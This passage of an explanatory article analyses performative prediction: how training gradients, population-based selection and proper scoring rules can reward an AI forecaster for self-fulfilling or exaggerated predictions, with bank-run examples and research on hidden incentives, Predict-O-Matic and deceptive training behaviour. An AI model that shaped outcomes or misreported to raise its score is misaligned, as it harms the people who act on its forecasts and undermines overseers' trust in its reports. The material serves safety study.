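- With the weights fixed, the slope is f(p)S′(p, 1) + (1 − f(p))S′(p, 0), where the prime marks a slope with respect to p. This is the stop-gradient.
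- With the scores fixed, the slope is f′(p) × (S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)). This is the influence term, which the stop-gradient leaves out.

The full gradient is the sum of the two. For the quadratic rule, this gives:

stop-gradient = 4(f(p) − p)

full gradient = 4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2)f′(p)

The influence term is the product of two quantities: how much the announcement moves the probability of a run, and how much higher the model scores if a run occurs than if it doesn't. At p = 0.5 the model scores the same either way, so the term is zero. When the response is self-fulfilling, the term pushes forecasts above one half up and forecasts below one half down. For other smooth strictly proper rules, the slope of the rule's bowl-shaped curve at p replaces 4p − 2, and the rate at which that slope changes replaces 4.

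The table gives both gradients for the bank-run function from the previous section.

| Announced p | Stop-gradient | Influence term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| 0.55 | −0.05 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0 | +0.49 | +0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0 | +1.02 | +1.02 |
| 1.00 | −0.22 | +0.53 | +0.31 |

At each of the three fixed points, the stop-gradient is zero but the full gradient is not, so training on the full gradient moves the forecast away from all of them. At a forecast of 55 percent, the two gradients have opposite signs. The true risk there is 53.8 percent, so the stop-gradient lowers the forecast. The full gradient raises it because a higher forecast makes runs easier to predict.

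If f is flat, the influence term is zero and the two gradients are the same. A developer who trains only on questions settled before the model answered can therefore use either kind of update without rewarding influence.

### The oracle game

Treutlein and Hudson also describe the stop-gradient as an "oracle game", where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. One player chooses the announcement p and receives the expected score S(p, q). The other chooses q, the probability that the oracle's model of the world assigns to the outcome, and loses more the further q is from f(p).

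A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices at which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Under a strictly proper rule, the forecasting player's best choice is p = q, and the modelling player's best choice is q = f(p). Both conditions hold exactly when f(p) = p, so the bank-run game has three equilibria, at 10, 60 and 90 percent.

The players could be two parts of one AI system, one that models the world and one that makes forecasts from that model. If they take turns giving their best reply, the modelling part sets q to f(p) and the forecasting part sets p to q, so together they carry out repeated retraining.

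Suppose instead that the forecaster moves first and knows that the other player will reply with q = f(p). The forecaster then maximizes S(p, f(p)) and announces the performative optimum. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. The payoffs and the readers are the same as before, but the forecaster now considers how the reply depends on p, just as the full gradient includes f′(p).

### Which fixed points attract training

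All three fixed points of the bank are equilibria of the oracle game, but training reaches only two of them, apart from a start at exactly 60 percent. To see why, suppose that the forecast is a small distance e above a fixed point. The true probability is then about f′e above it, where f′ is the slope of f at that point. If each update corrects a share k of the observed error, the distance after the update is

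(1 − k(1 − f′)) × e.

When the slope is above 1, the factor in front of e is greater than 1 for every positive k, so the forecast moves away from the fixed point. When the slope is below 1, the factor lies between −1 and 1 for small enough k, and the forecast approaches the fixed point. Full retraining corrects the whole error at once, so k = 1 and the factor is f′, which means the slope must also be above −1 for the forecast to converge. Treutlein and Hudson prove both results for smooth f near a fixed point. Unlike the theorem on repeated retraining of parameterized models, this rule does not require the influence to be weak everywhere, so it also covers loops with several fixed points.

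The lower limit matters for self-defeating predictions. In the grain market with a slope of −1, where correcting the full error makes the forecast alternate between 110 and 90, a forecaster who corrects only half of each error gets from 110 to the correct forecast of 100 in one step. Smaller steps do not help when the slope is above 1, because every correction moves the forecast away from the correct one.

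The slopes at the bank's three fixed points are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so training moves toward the outer two and away from the middle one. Elsewhere, the sign of f(p) − p determines which way the forecast moves. Training lowers it between 10 and 60 percent, where runs are rarer than announced, and raises it between 60 and 90 percent, where they are more common than announced. Training therefore ends at 10 percent if it starts below 60, and at 90 percent if it starts above 60.

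Suppose a new model starts at 50 percent because it knows nothing about banks. With full retraining on plentiful data, its next four forecasts are 47.6, 44.6, 41.0 and 36.7 percent, and it reaches 10.3 percent after twelve rounds. Models that start at 59 and 61 percent reach 50 and 68 percent after eleven rounds and keep moving in opposite directions. These numbers are only illustrative because Oesterheld and colleagues made up the response function, but any continuous f that crosses the diagonal at several fixed points has similar dividing lines between starting forecasts that lead to different outcomes.

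Real updates use individual outcomes, so they depend partly on chance. If the forecast is 60 percent and each update corrects 5 percent of the error, a run in the first week raises the forecast to 62 percent and a quiet week lowers it to 57. A few early weeks can determine which of two very different forecasts the newspaper prints for years. If the steps never shrink, the forecast keeps fluctuating around its fixed point and may eventually cross the dividing line.

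Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in letting accidents such as the starting value determine the fixed point, because the model then does not optimize the choice for any goal. This makes the outcome harder to exploit, but the outcome can still be bad. The forecast of 90 percent hurts the bank's depositors just as much if nobody intended it. Treutlein and Hudson therefore claim greater safety only where there is a single fixed point and it is safe, or where a randomly chosen one is likely to be safe.

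### What a score maximizer announces

A forecaster that maximizes the expected quadratic score announces 100 percent, which is not one of the bank's fixed points. The true risk of a run is then 94.6 percent. The score is 1 if the run occurs and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. The expected score is at most 0.82 at the fixed points, and only 0.838 for announcing 0 percent, because the risk of a run is then still 8.1 percent.

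The full gradient does not always lead to this maximum, because it has a second resting point at about 3 percent, where the true risk is about 8 percent and the expected score is 0.844. Training that starts below about 52 percent ends there, and training that starts above it ends at 100 percent. So a model that starts at 55 percent ends at 100 percent, and the newspaper tells depositors that the bank is certain to fail, whereas with a stop-gradient the same model ends at 10 percent and the newspaper calms them.

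### Methods that give credit for influence

A designer can rarely see f and doesn't write either gradient down. The choice of algorithm determines which one the training follows.

Fitting a model to recorded outcomes, one at a time or in batches, follows the stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson show that the same is true of a method that averages the losses of many past forecasts. This method can converge only to fixed points.

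A policy gradient follows the full gradient. The model samples an announcement and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Suppose the newspaper's model sometimes announces 55 percent and sometimes 60. The average scores are 0.503 and 0.520, so the method makes 60 percent more frequent. The scores already include each announcement's effect on the bank, so the method doesn't have to compute f′. Developers often use such methods when a language model writes out its reasoning before it states a number, because they can't compute a slope through randomly sampled words.

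A learned value function selects the same answer. The developer tries many announcements, records the average score that follows each, and has the model announce the one with the highest average. For the bank, the average for 100 percent would converge to 0.892, the highest of any announcement, so the model would announce 100 percent. Some researchers on performative prediction deliberately estimate the influence term because they want the lowest loss after deployment, not an accurate report.

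Treutlein and Hudson suggest a way to keep the stop-gradient when a developer cannot differentiate the score. It borrows from decoupled approval, in which the action a system takes and the action that receives feedback are separate random draws. In the newspaper's case, the model would draw two forecasts independently. The newspaper would print one and score the other against what then happened. The scored forecast has no effect on the outcome, so the update can't reward it for influencing what happened.

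The same distinction appears in online learning theory, which measures a forecaster by its regret, the additional score that the best adviser would have earned. Treutlein and Hudson judge the adviser by the outcomes that followed the model's own announcements. The best advice is then f(p), and under the quadratic rule the expected regret in each round is 2(f(p) − p)². They prove that average regret goes to zero if and only if the average prediction error does. A model could achieve this while alternating between 10 and 90 percent. Other researchers judge the adviser by the outcomes that the adviser's own forecasts would have caused, and under that comparison only performatively optimal forecasts avoid regret. An auditor can therefore learn little from a claim that an algorithm has "no regret" without knowing which outcomes the comparison uses.

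### Hidden incentives in an outer loop

Developers usually train several versions of a model with different learning rates or random starting points, save checkpoints of each, and keep the version that does best. This selection can reward a model for influencing the outcomes it predicts, even if every training update uses a stop-gradient.

Suppose the newspaper tests two versions of its forecaster on comparable banks. One announces 90 percent, which is accurate, and scores 0.82 on average. The other, whose training stopped early, announces 97 percent, although the true risk is 93.6 percent once that is announced. It scores 0.878, so the newspaper keeps the less accurate forecaster. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes consequence-invariant training, a standard that excludes such feedback, including choosing among checkpoints by errors measured after deployment.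 Comparing the versions on outcomes recorded before any of them was in use would not have favored the exaggeration.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this effect in small experiments. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's data that the system itself causes. They call an incentive hidden if the system could do better by causing such a shift but its training does not teach it to.

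The outer loop was mainly population-based training, which trains many models in parallel. After a set number of steps (the interval), it replaces the worst 20 percent of models with copies of models from the best 20 percent and slightly alters the training settings at random. Because it copies the parameters as well as the settings, it can select directly for models that influence their data.

In the first test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now but lowers the error later. Models trained with ordinary gradient training passed the test, which means they almost never made such predictions for the later gain. Models trained with population-based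 training often failed.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the model plays against its own previous move. The rewards in each round are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected in the last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated in the last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point in the current round but loses a full point in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the learning algorithm to optimize only the current reward, so a model that learns as intended should defect. Models trained with ordinary policy gradients did defect. Adding population-based training often led models to cooperate, especially with large populations (the experiments used 10, 100 and 1,000 models) and short intervals between selection steps.

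Cooperation emerged even with an interval of a single step, when the outer loop could not have added up rewards over time. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation. A model that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards when selection happens. In a separate experiment, an outer loop that maximized the summed reward of an interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. This supports their view that a long horizon and a correlation can each reveal the incentive.

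The correlation can mislead a learner without any outer loop. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, and Krueger and colleagues again set it to ignore future rewards. The learner still cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. In these runs, an occasional defection after cooperation earned 0.5 and raised the estimate for defecting, but further defections earned −0.5 and lowered it again. The estimates for cooperating and defecting both stayed around −0.07. The failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, but they depended on a special start, with one artificial memory of a defection and an initial state of cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the learner always defected.

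The researchers also tried a remedy, context swapping, which moves each model to a different copy of the environment at every step. A model that cooperates then benefits the next model in that copy instead of itself, so the outer loop is less likely to select it. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in most settings, though up to 20 percent remained with 10 models and an interval of one step. With swapping, no Q-learning run was mostly cooperative.

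The third experiment simulated a news service with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones and affected whether that type of user came back. Over 20 trials with 20 models each, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. When models of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training above 60 percent accuracy and less below it. Context swapping did not help.

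Krueger and colleagues built the influence into the simulation, so their results are evidence about training methods, not real audiences. The pattern also held only when the mix of users changed faster than their interests and the initial mix was roughly even. Still, the tests show that a developer who knows only the loss function and the intended time horizon can't infer what training rewards. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, uses the Q-learning result to make this point.

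*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, written later by one of the three researchers, proposes running the prisoner's dilemma on large language models but reports no results. The main difficulty is that the test evaluates learning algorithms, whereas a pretrained language model is the product of one. A tester could describe the goal in a prompt, but the result might depend on the wording. The tester could instead train the model further on the game, rewarding it only for the current round, and treat cooperation as a serious warning. A commenter objected that the model might just be imitating a far-sighted character from its training text. The original paper may also be in the model's training text.

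### The dispute over ordinary predictors

People on AI safety forums debate whether a powerful predictor will seek out self-fulfilling answers even if nobody adds an outer loop or a policy gradient. The debate goes back to Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a start-up whose machine will answer any question about the future. An intern points out that the answers will shape events. If several predictions would each come true once made, the machine has to choose one somehow. The founder suggests choosing at random. The intern replies that companies and even nations may rise or fall depending on the choice, and wants to teach the machine human values. The idea appalls the founder, who expects customers to see such a machine as a manipulator.

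John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that the machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He argued that its world model might well include a device called Predict-O-Matic, but without special code, nothing would identify that device as the machine itself. The machine also couldn't have access to its answer while still computing it. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that training favors simple models. A model with one mechanism for making predictions and another for representing its own predictions stores the same information twice, so a simpler model would use one mechanism for both. Maxwell replied that a model learns about itself only from data, as it does about everything else, and that most training data are about other things.

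Lukas Finnveden argued that if predictions affect the outcomes a model is trained on, training will favor a model that happens to find fixed points, because its predictions come true. He agreed with Maxwell that a model probably won't behave this way if it learns only from data it can't affect and doesn't change after that.

The two gradients support Finnveden's distinction and add to it. When outcomes respond to announcements, even a stop-gradient moves the model towards fixed points, and the one-parameter forecaster above reaches one without any representation of itself. But the stop-gradient has no term that favors the fixed point with the highest score, and it may fail to reach any fixed point. Demski replied to Maxwell that a system that does not explicitly look for fixed points may converge to one anyway or may produce inconsistent answers forever.

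Training on historical data raises a different problem. In a separate post, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein argue that such data contain no case in which the model's answer affected the outcome, so they can't determine what the model will do once its answers matter. Suppose that the risk of a run is 25 percent if the newspaper prints nothing, and that three models have learned this equally well from old records:

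- One model always reports the risk without publication. It announces 25 percent, and the true risk becomes 20 percent.
- Another model looks for an answer that remains correct after publication. It announces 10, 60 or 90 percent.
- A third model looks for the answer with the highest expected score. It announces 100 percent.

All three have the same loss on the historical data, so the loss does not determine which one a developer gets. That depends on how the learning process generalizes, which the theory of gradients does not cover. Hudson and Treutlein want a model that ignores every effect of its own answer, but they think such a model is unlikely to arise by default and know of no training process that would make it more likely.

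Others answer that the problem is credit assignment, which developers can control. Training a model on whether its predictions came true rewards self-fulfilment if people read the predictions and acted on them first. A prediction that nobody sees until its outcome is known can't have scored well by influencing events. The counterfactual oracle proposal therefore trains a model only on answers that nobody has read. This removes the incentive for self-fulfilment from the training data as long as no information about the answers leaks out. It doesn't settle how a capable model will generalize, since such a model might work out that self-fulfilling answers exist without having been trained on one.

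A predictor can also reach a fixed point without training. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell describes operators who keep asking a machine the same question. The machine takes into account how people will respond to its previous answer, and this repeats until the answers stop changing. If it predicts those responses correctly, its answers follow the same sequence as under full retraining. Starting from 50 percent, the bank's forecast would fall to about 10 percent in a dozen queries, although the model's parameters never change. Two predictors that read each other's answers could also reach a fixed point this way.

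A predictor's accuracy can also rise because people adapt to it. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI system predicted their choices by a fixed policy. Its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent during the experiment because the participants changed their behavior. The increase came from the version that always predicted two boxes, while accuracy stayed about the same when the system always predicted one. An auditor who sees a deployed model's accuracy rise therefore can't conclude that its training rewarded influence, or even that the model has improved.

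The intern's question remains open wherever several fixed points exist. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes an AI system that makes predictions without pursuing goals, acknowledges that even a purely predictive system may in effect be free to choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. In the design of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the predictor only estimates what would follow from each possible announcement, and a separate component chooses among the consistent announcements by explicit criteria that people can audit. In the bank example, someone would have to write down that 10 percent is better than 90, the kind of value judgement that the founder in Demski's story wanted to keep out of the machine.

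## How far proper scoring rules keep a predictor honest

A forecaster that maximizes its expected score will usually misreport if its reports can influence the outcome, even under a strictly proper scoring rule. Training with a stop-gradient avoids this problem, but methods that give the forecaster credit for its influence do not. The size of the error depends on the scoring rule and on how strongly people react to the forecast.

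Oesterheld and colleagues analyze a forecaster, human or AI, that knows the response function f and works for a client who doesn't. They call a report honest if it matches what the forecaster believes about the outcome given that report, so the honest reports are the fixed points. A forecaster with mistaken beliefs about its readers could be honest and still wrong, but the examples below assume its beliefs are correct.

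### Why the best report is rarely a fixed point

The analysis starts from a theorem that the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery published in 2007. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when its expected score has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

Here p is the report and q is the true probability. G is the bowl-shaped curve of honest scores from the first section, and g is its slope. G is strictly convex, meaning that it bends upward with no straight stretches. The right-hand side is the height at q of the tangent to G at p, so designing a strictly proper rule amounts to choosing G. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)² and g(p) = 4p − 2.

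The slope g(p) is also the forecaster's stake in the event, meaning how much higher its score is if the event happens than if it doesn't. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster that has reported a 70 percent risk of a bank run scores 0.8 points more if the run happens. This stake is harmless if the forecaster can't affect the bank, but otherwise it gives the forecaster a reason to make the run more likely.

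Suppose that 70 percent is the only fixed point and that the true risk moves by a quarter of any change in the report. If the forecaster reports 71 percent instead of 70, the risk rises to 70.25 percent. This makes the event slightly more predictable, which adds 0.0020 to the expected score, while the error of 0.75 percentage points subtracts only 0.0001. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so it is almost zero for a tiny error, whereas the gain from greater predictability grows in proportion to the change in the report.

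In general, replacing q with f(p) and taking the slope gives g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p), which is the full gradient from the previous section. At a fixed point the first term is zero. The second term is also zero if the fixed point lies at the bottom of the bowl, where the forecaster has no stake (g(p) = 0), or if small changes in the report don't affect the outcome (f′(p) = 0). At every other fixed point between 0 and 1, the forecaster can raise its expected score by changing its report slightly.

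Proposition 1 of Oesterheld and colleagues shows that no strictly proper scoring rule always avoids this. For every such rule and every p* strictly between 0 and 1, some response function has p* as its only fixed point and a Lipschitz constant below 1, yet gives another report a higher score than p*. The proof begins with readers who make every forecast come true. Every report is then accurate, and because G is bowl-shaped, some report p′ scores higher than p*. Weakening the readers' reaction very slightly, so that the true probability always lies a little closer to p* than the report does, leaves p* as the only fixed point. The scores hardly change, so p′ still scores higher.

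A predictor can score higher by misreporting even when the fixed point is at 50 percent, where the quadratic rule gives honest reports their lowest expected score. If the response has slope 0.6, an honest report of 50 percent has an expected score of 0.5. A report of 100 percent makes the true probability 80 percent and has an expected score of 0.6.

Theorem 2 shows that if a smooth response function f is chosen at random, then with probability 1 no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is a best report. The theorem requires a twice differentiable scoring rule and a random choice that spreads its probability smoothly over the possible values of f and its slope. Exceptions, such as a fixed point at exactly 50 percent under the quadratic rule, then have probability zero. The condition on the random choice excludes situations with a nonzero probability that nobody reacts to the prediction. The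 theorem does cover very weak influence, where the best report may differ from a fixed point by a negligible amount.

### A worked example

To see how large the error can be, let f(p) = 0.7 + w(p − 0.7). The fixed point is 70 percent, and the slope w measures how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. Under the quadratic rule, the full gradient is zero at p = (0.7 − 1.2w)/(1 − 2w), which is the best report if w is at most 0.375. For larger w below 1, the best report is 1.

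| Slope w | Best report | True probability | Error | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.580 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.7025 | 0.0225 | 0.581 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.075 | 0.590 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 0.8125 | 0.1875 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.700 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.940 |

An honest report of 70 percent has an expected score of 0.58 in every row. With a slope of 0.25, the forecaster raises its expected score by only 0.01 while becoming 7.5 percentage points less accurate. A training process with noisy scores might take a long time to find such a small advantage, but the scoring rule does nothing to prevent it.

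The error grows with the influence at first, then shrinks because the report cannot go above 1 and the true probability moves closer to it. With a slope of 0.9 the error is only 3 points, but the forecaster has raised the risk from 70 to 97 percent. An auditor who measured only accuracy would rate this forecaster above the one with a slope of 0.25, which raised the risk by 2.5 points.

### Bounds on the error

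If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the full gradient is zero there, and rearranging it gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The error is therefore the strength of the influence times the forecaster's stake, g(p), divided by g′(p), the curvature of the bowl, which determines how much an error lowers the expected score. For the quadratic rule, g(p)/g′(p) is p − ½. If L is the Lipschitz constant of f, the error is at most L × |p − ½|, which is never more than L/2 because p lies between 0 and 1.

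In the example with w = 0.25, the bound L/2 allows an error of 12.5 points, and the actual error is 7.5. The sharper version, which uses the known report of 80 percent, gives 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, exactly the actual error. The error would reach the full 12.5 points if the honest report were 83.3 percent, because the forecaster would then report 100 percent and the true probability would be 87.5 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues confirmed numerically that for linear responses to a two-outcome forecast, the worst-case error reaches the bound for slopes up to one half. Above one half, the largest possible error falls again.

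Theorem 3 extends the bound to any number of outcomes. The report p and the truth f(p) are then lists of probabilities, and the distance between two lists is the square root of the summed squared differences. For two outcomes, this distance is √2 times the gap in probability. The theorem states that a best report satisfies

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖Df(p)‖ × ‖g(p)‖ / γ,

where ‖Df(p)‖ is the largest slope of f at p in any direction, ‖g(p)‖ is the steepness of the bowl at p, and γ is a lower limit on its curvature there.

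To prove this, Oesterheld and colleagues consider moving the report a small step from p straight toward f(p). If the error is d, the step gains at least γd in expected score per unit of distance through better accuracy, and loses at most ‖Df(p)‖ × ‖g(p)‖ per unit through its effect on the outcome. Since p is the best report, the gain can't exceed the loss, so d is at most ‖Df(p)‖ × ‖g(p)‖ / γ.

The logarithmic rule has a bound of about 0.22L for two outcomes, less than half that of the quadratic rule. In the example with w = 0.25, the best report under the logarithmic rule is about 77 percent, while the true probability is about 72 percent. Reporting 100 percent is never worthwhile under this rule unless the event is certain, because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite.

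But a small error in percentage points can be a serious mistake about a rare event. Suppose the fixed point is a 1 percent risk of disaster and the slope is again 0.25. Under the logarithmic rule, the best report is about 0.35 percent, while the true risk is about 0.84 percent. The forecaster is off by only half a percentage point but has understated the risk by more than half. In their simulations, Oesterheld and colleagues also found that errors remained large for fixed points near 0 and 1 when measured in log-odds, which reflect such ratios.

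If L is below 1, a bound on the error also limits how far the best report p can be from the fixed point p*. The distance from p to p* is at most the distance from p to f(p) plus the distance from f(p) to p*. The first distance is the error, and the second is at most L times the distance from p to p*, because f(p*) = p*. The distance from p to p* is therefore at most the error divided by 1 − L, which is Theorem 4. In the worked example with w = 0.25, this bound is 0.075/0.75 = 0.1, exactly the distance between 80 and 70 percent.

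The limit becomes useless as L approaches 1. Suppose that the risk of a bank run is 20 percent after any forecast of up to 20 percent, and that every further point in the forecast adds 0.97 points to the risk. The only fixed point is 20 percent, where the expected quadratic score is 0.68. A forecast of 100 percent makes the true risk 97.6 percent, an error of just 2.4 points, and has an expected score of 0.952. A score maximizer therefore forecasts a run with certainty, even though the only honest forecast is 20 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues use the mirror image of this function to prove that for every strictly proper rule, the distance between the score-maximizing forecast and the fixed point can be arbitrarily close to the largest distance possible, even when L is below 1.

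Theorem 4 resembles Perdomo and colleagues' bound on the distance between stable and optimal models. They could shrink that distance by adding a penalty to the loss, but adding such a penalty to a scoring rule would make it improper. The forecaster would then have a reason to misreport even on events the forecast can't influence, such as an eclipse.

### Nearly honest reports for two outcomes

By the formula for the error, the designer can keep the error small for any response with a limited slope by choosing a bowl whose slope g is always small compared with its curvature g′. One such bowl is the exponential G(p) = e^(Kp)/K. Its slope is e^(Kp) and its curvature is K × e^(Kp), so g/g′ is 1/K everywhere. The rule gives a score of e^(Kp) × (1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens and e^(Kp) × (1/K − p) if it doesn't.

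The error is then at most L/K, so K = L/ε keeps it within any chosen ε. If L is less than 1, K = L/((1 − L)ε) keeps the report within ε of the only fixed point. This is Theorem 5. In the worked example with w = 0.25, K = 25 limits the error to one percentage point. The best report falls from 80 to 71.3 percent, and the true probability is then 70.3 percent.

The drawback is that the exponential rule makes the stakes very uneven. The penalty for overstating the probability by a given amount is proportional to e^(Kq), where q is the true probability. With K = 25, the penalty for the same misreport is about 270,000 times as large when the true probability is 75 percent as when it is 25 percent. If a human forecaster lost one cent for it at 25 percent, they would lose about $2,700 at 75 percent. Doubling L or halving the permitted error squares this ratio.

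Oesterheld and colleagues consider such rules impractical. A client would have to pay very large sums for accuracy at some probabilities and almost nothing at others. An AI model trained on such a rule might learn to predict high probabilities well and intermediate ones badly, because errors at intermediate probabilities would hardly affect its score.

Theorem 6 shows that every proper rule with a similar guarantee has this defect. To keep the error below ε for all responses with slopes up to L, the ratio g/g′ must stay near or below ε/L. The slope of the bowl must therefore grow at a rate of roughly L/ε times its own size, which means it grows exponentially.

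The theorem gives a lower bound on the ratio between the highest and lowest penalty for a fixed misreport. For L = 1 and true probabilities between 25 and 75 percent, the bound is about 7 if the error must stay below one percentage point, about 1,100 for half a point, and about 29 million for a quarter of a point. These bounds are far below the ratios of the exponential rule, so the theorem does not rule out less extreme rules with the same guarantee.

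One such rule averages the exponential bowl with its mirror image, so it treats the event and its absence alike. Its ratio g/g′ also never exceeds 1/K in absolute value. With K = 25, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 260 times as much at 25 or 75 percent as at 50 percent. This is still very uneven, but much less so than a factor of 270,000.

All these rules require the designer to know an upper limit for L, which a few deployments can't establish without further assumptions.

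### Three or more outcomes

For forecasts with more than two outcomes, no choice of proper rule makes the error arbitrarily small. Theorem 7 states this for three outcomes, such as no run, a partial run and a full run. For every L above zero, there is an error size that every proper rule allows for some response with Lipschitz constant L.

With three outcomes, G is a bowl above the triangle of possible forecasts. The expected score of an honest report is constant along each contour line of the bowl. If the forecaster shifts its report along a contour, the report becomes inaccurate, but this lowers the expected score only slightly as long as the contour is nearly straight. The proof constructs readers who respond to such a shift by moving the true distribution uphill, toward forecasts with higher scores. This raises the expected score by more than the inaccuracy lowers it, so the forecaster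 shifts its report.

With two outcomes, the forecasts lie on a line, so there is no sideways direction, and a designer can penalize errors heavily by making the bowl steepen quickly. With three outcomes, the designer would need contours that bend sharply everywhere. This is impossible because the bowl's contours are convex curves, and a convex curve around a circle of a given size must have long stretches that bend only gently.

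However, the proven minimum error is only about 0.013 × L for weak influence, in the distance defined above, while the upper bound for the quadratic rule with three outcomes is about 0.82 × L. The theorem therefore shows that some error is unavoidable, but not that it must be as large as that upper bound. The proof also relies on readers who react in an unusual way, so a designer who knows more about the real response than its Lipschitz constant may be able to do better.

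Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five outcomes to see how large errors typically are under the quadratic rule. In each run, they randomly chose, for each outcome, the true distribution that would follow if the forecaster declared that outcome certain. A forecast that divided its probability among several outcomes led to a mixture of these distributions, weighted by those probabilities. They abandoned 52 of the 1,000 runs because the program did not finish within two minutes, which left 948.

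| Measure | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the best report | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Distance from the best report to the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

An error of 0.100 could mean that the forecaster overstated the probability of one outcome by seven percentage points and understated another by seven. The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even forecast of 20 percent for each outcome (0.41) than with the Lipschitz constant (0.31), which measures the strength of the influence.

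The bound that uses only the Lipschitz constant was much too loose here, exceeding the actual error by 0.404 on average. The version that also uses the submitted report exceeded the error by only 0.064, but a client can't compute it before seeing the report.

The influence in these runs was strong, since the mean error and the mean excess of the bound together imply an average Lipschitz constant of about 0.56. Few forecasters influence what they predict this strongly, so the averages are not estimates for ordinary forecasts. They describe what a score maximizer would do if people reacted to it strongly and linearly.

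### The preference among fixed points

A rule that makes reports nearly honest can still leave the forecaster with a strong preference about the outcome. At a fixed point the report is accurate, so the expected score is G(p). Because G is bowl-shaped, the highest-scoring fixed point is never a weighted average of other fixed points. With two outcomes, it is therefore the fixed point with the lowest or highest probability p.

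If the expected score of an honest forecast is symmetric around 50 percent, as it is under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, the forecaster prefers the fixed point farthest from 50 percent, where the outcome is most predictable. In the bank example, the fixed points at 10 and 90 percent have equal expected scores, both higher than the score at 60 percent.

An asymmetric bowl can favor one outcome. The exponential bowl rises across the whole range from 0 to 1, so its forecaster always has a stake in the event happening. Suppose the newspaper uses this rule for the bank, with K = 125 to keep the error below one percentage point. The best report is then 91.3 percent, and the true risk is 90.8 percent. The forecast is almost perfectly honest, but the bank is very likely to fail, even though an equally honest forecast near 10 percent was available. With the mirror image of the rule, the best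 report is 9.5 percent and the true risk is 9.8 percent.

So the designer can control which outcome the forecaster prefers. One way is to add a bonus that depends only on the outcome, such as one point whenever no run occurs. The rule stays strictly proper when the forecaster has no influence, because the bonus doesn't affect which report is best, but a forecaster with influence now has a reason to prevent runs. The designer has to decide in advance which outcome is better, though, and the forecaster will misreport to pursue that outcome if the rule allows it.

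No strictly proper rule can make the forecaster indifferent between all possible fixed points. Indifference would require G to be constant, and a constant G gives every report the same score, whether or not it is accurate.

### Fixed payment and audits

A flat payment can still keep a forecaster honest if something outside the scoring rule punishes misreporting. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models this with audits. The event has probability p before anyone hears a forecast. The forecaster announces r, and an audit may then expose a misreport, in which case the forecaster pays a fine. The chance of exposure is zero when r = p and grows with the gap between them. For example, a court might order a financial institution to hand over the documents behind a key figure.

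Chan considers two kinds of influence:

- Under drift, the probability moves toward the forecast and becomes αr + (1 − α)p. This is the linear response from the worked example, with α in place of w.
- Under reversion, extreme forecasts make the outcome less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay home because a forecast has called her victory nearly certain. The new probability is an average of ½ and p, with a weight of 4(r − ½)² on ½.

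Chan proves that, under both kinds of influence, no fine added to a strictly proper rule is large enough to make the forecaster report p, unless p is 0, ½ or 1. Near p, the expected fine grows with the square of the report's distance from p, so the forecaster gains more from a small enough misreport than it loses in expected fines.

Larger fines do reduce the misreport. Suppose the expected fine is (m/2)(r − p)², where m combines the size of the fine with the strictness of the audit. Under drift and the quadratic rule, scaled so that the score is minus the squared error, the best report is

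r = p + α(2p − 1)/(m + 2 − 4α),

as long as the denominator is positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. With p = 0.7 and α = 0.25, the report is 80 percent without fines, as before. It falls to 75 percent with m = 1 and to 71 percent with m = 9.

Chan also compared the quadratic and logarithmic rules with the spherical rule, another common strictly proper rule, by computing the best reports numerically. Under drift, forecasters exaggerated, and no rule kept their reports closest to honest for every p. Under reversion, they reported probabilities too close to one half, though the quadratic and spherical rules kept reports closer to honest than the logarithmic rule did. A client who doesn't know how people will react therefore can't tell which of the three rules to choose.

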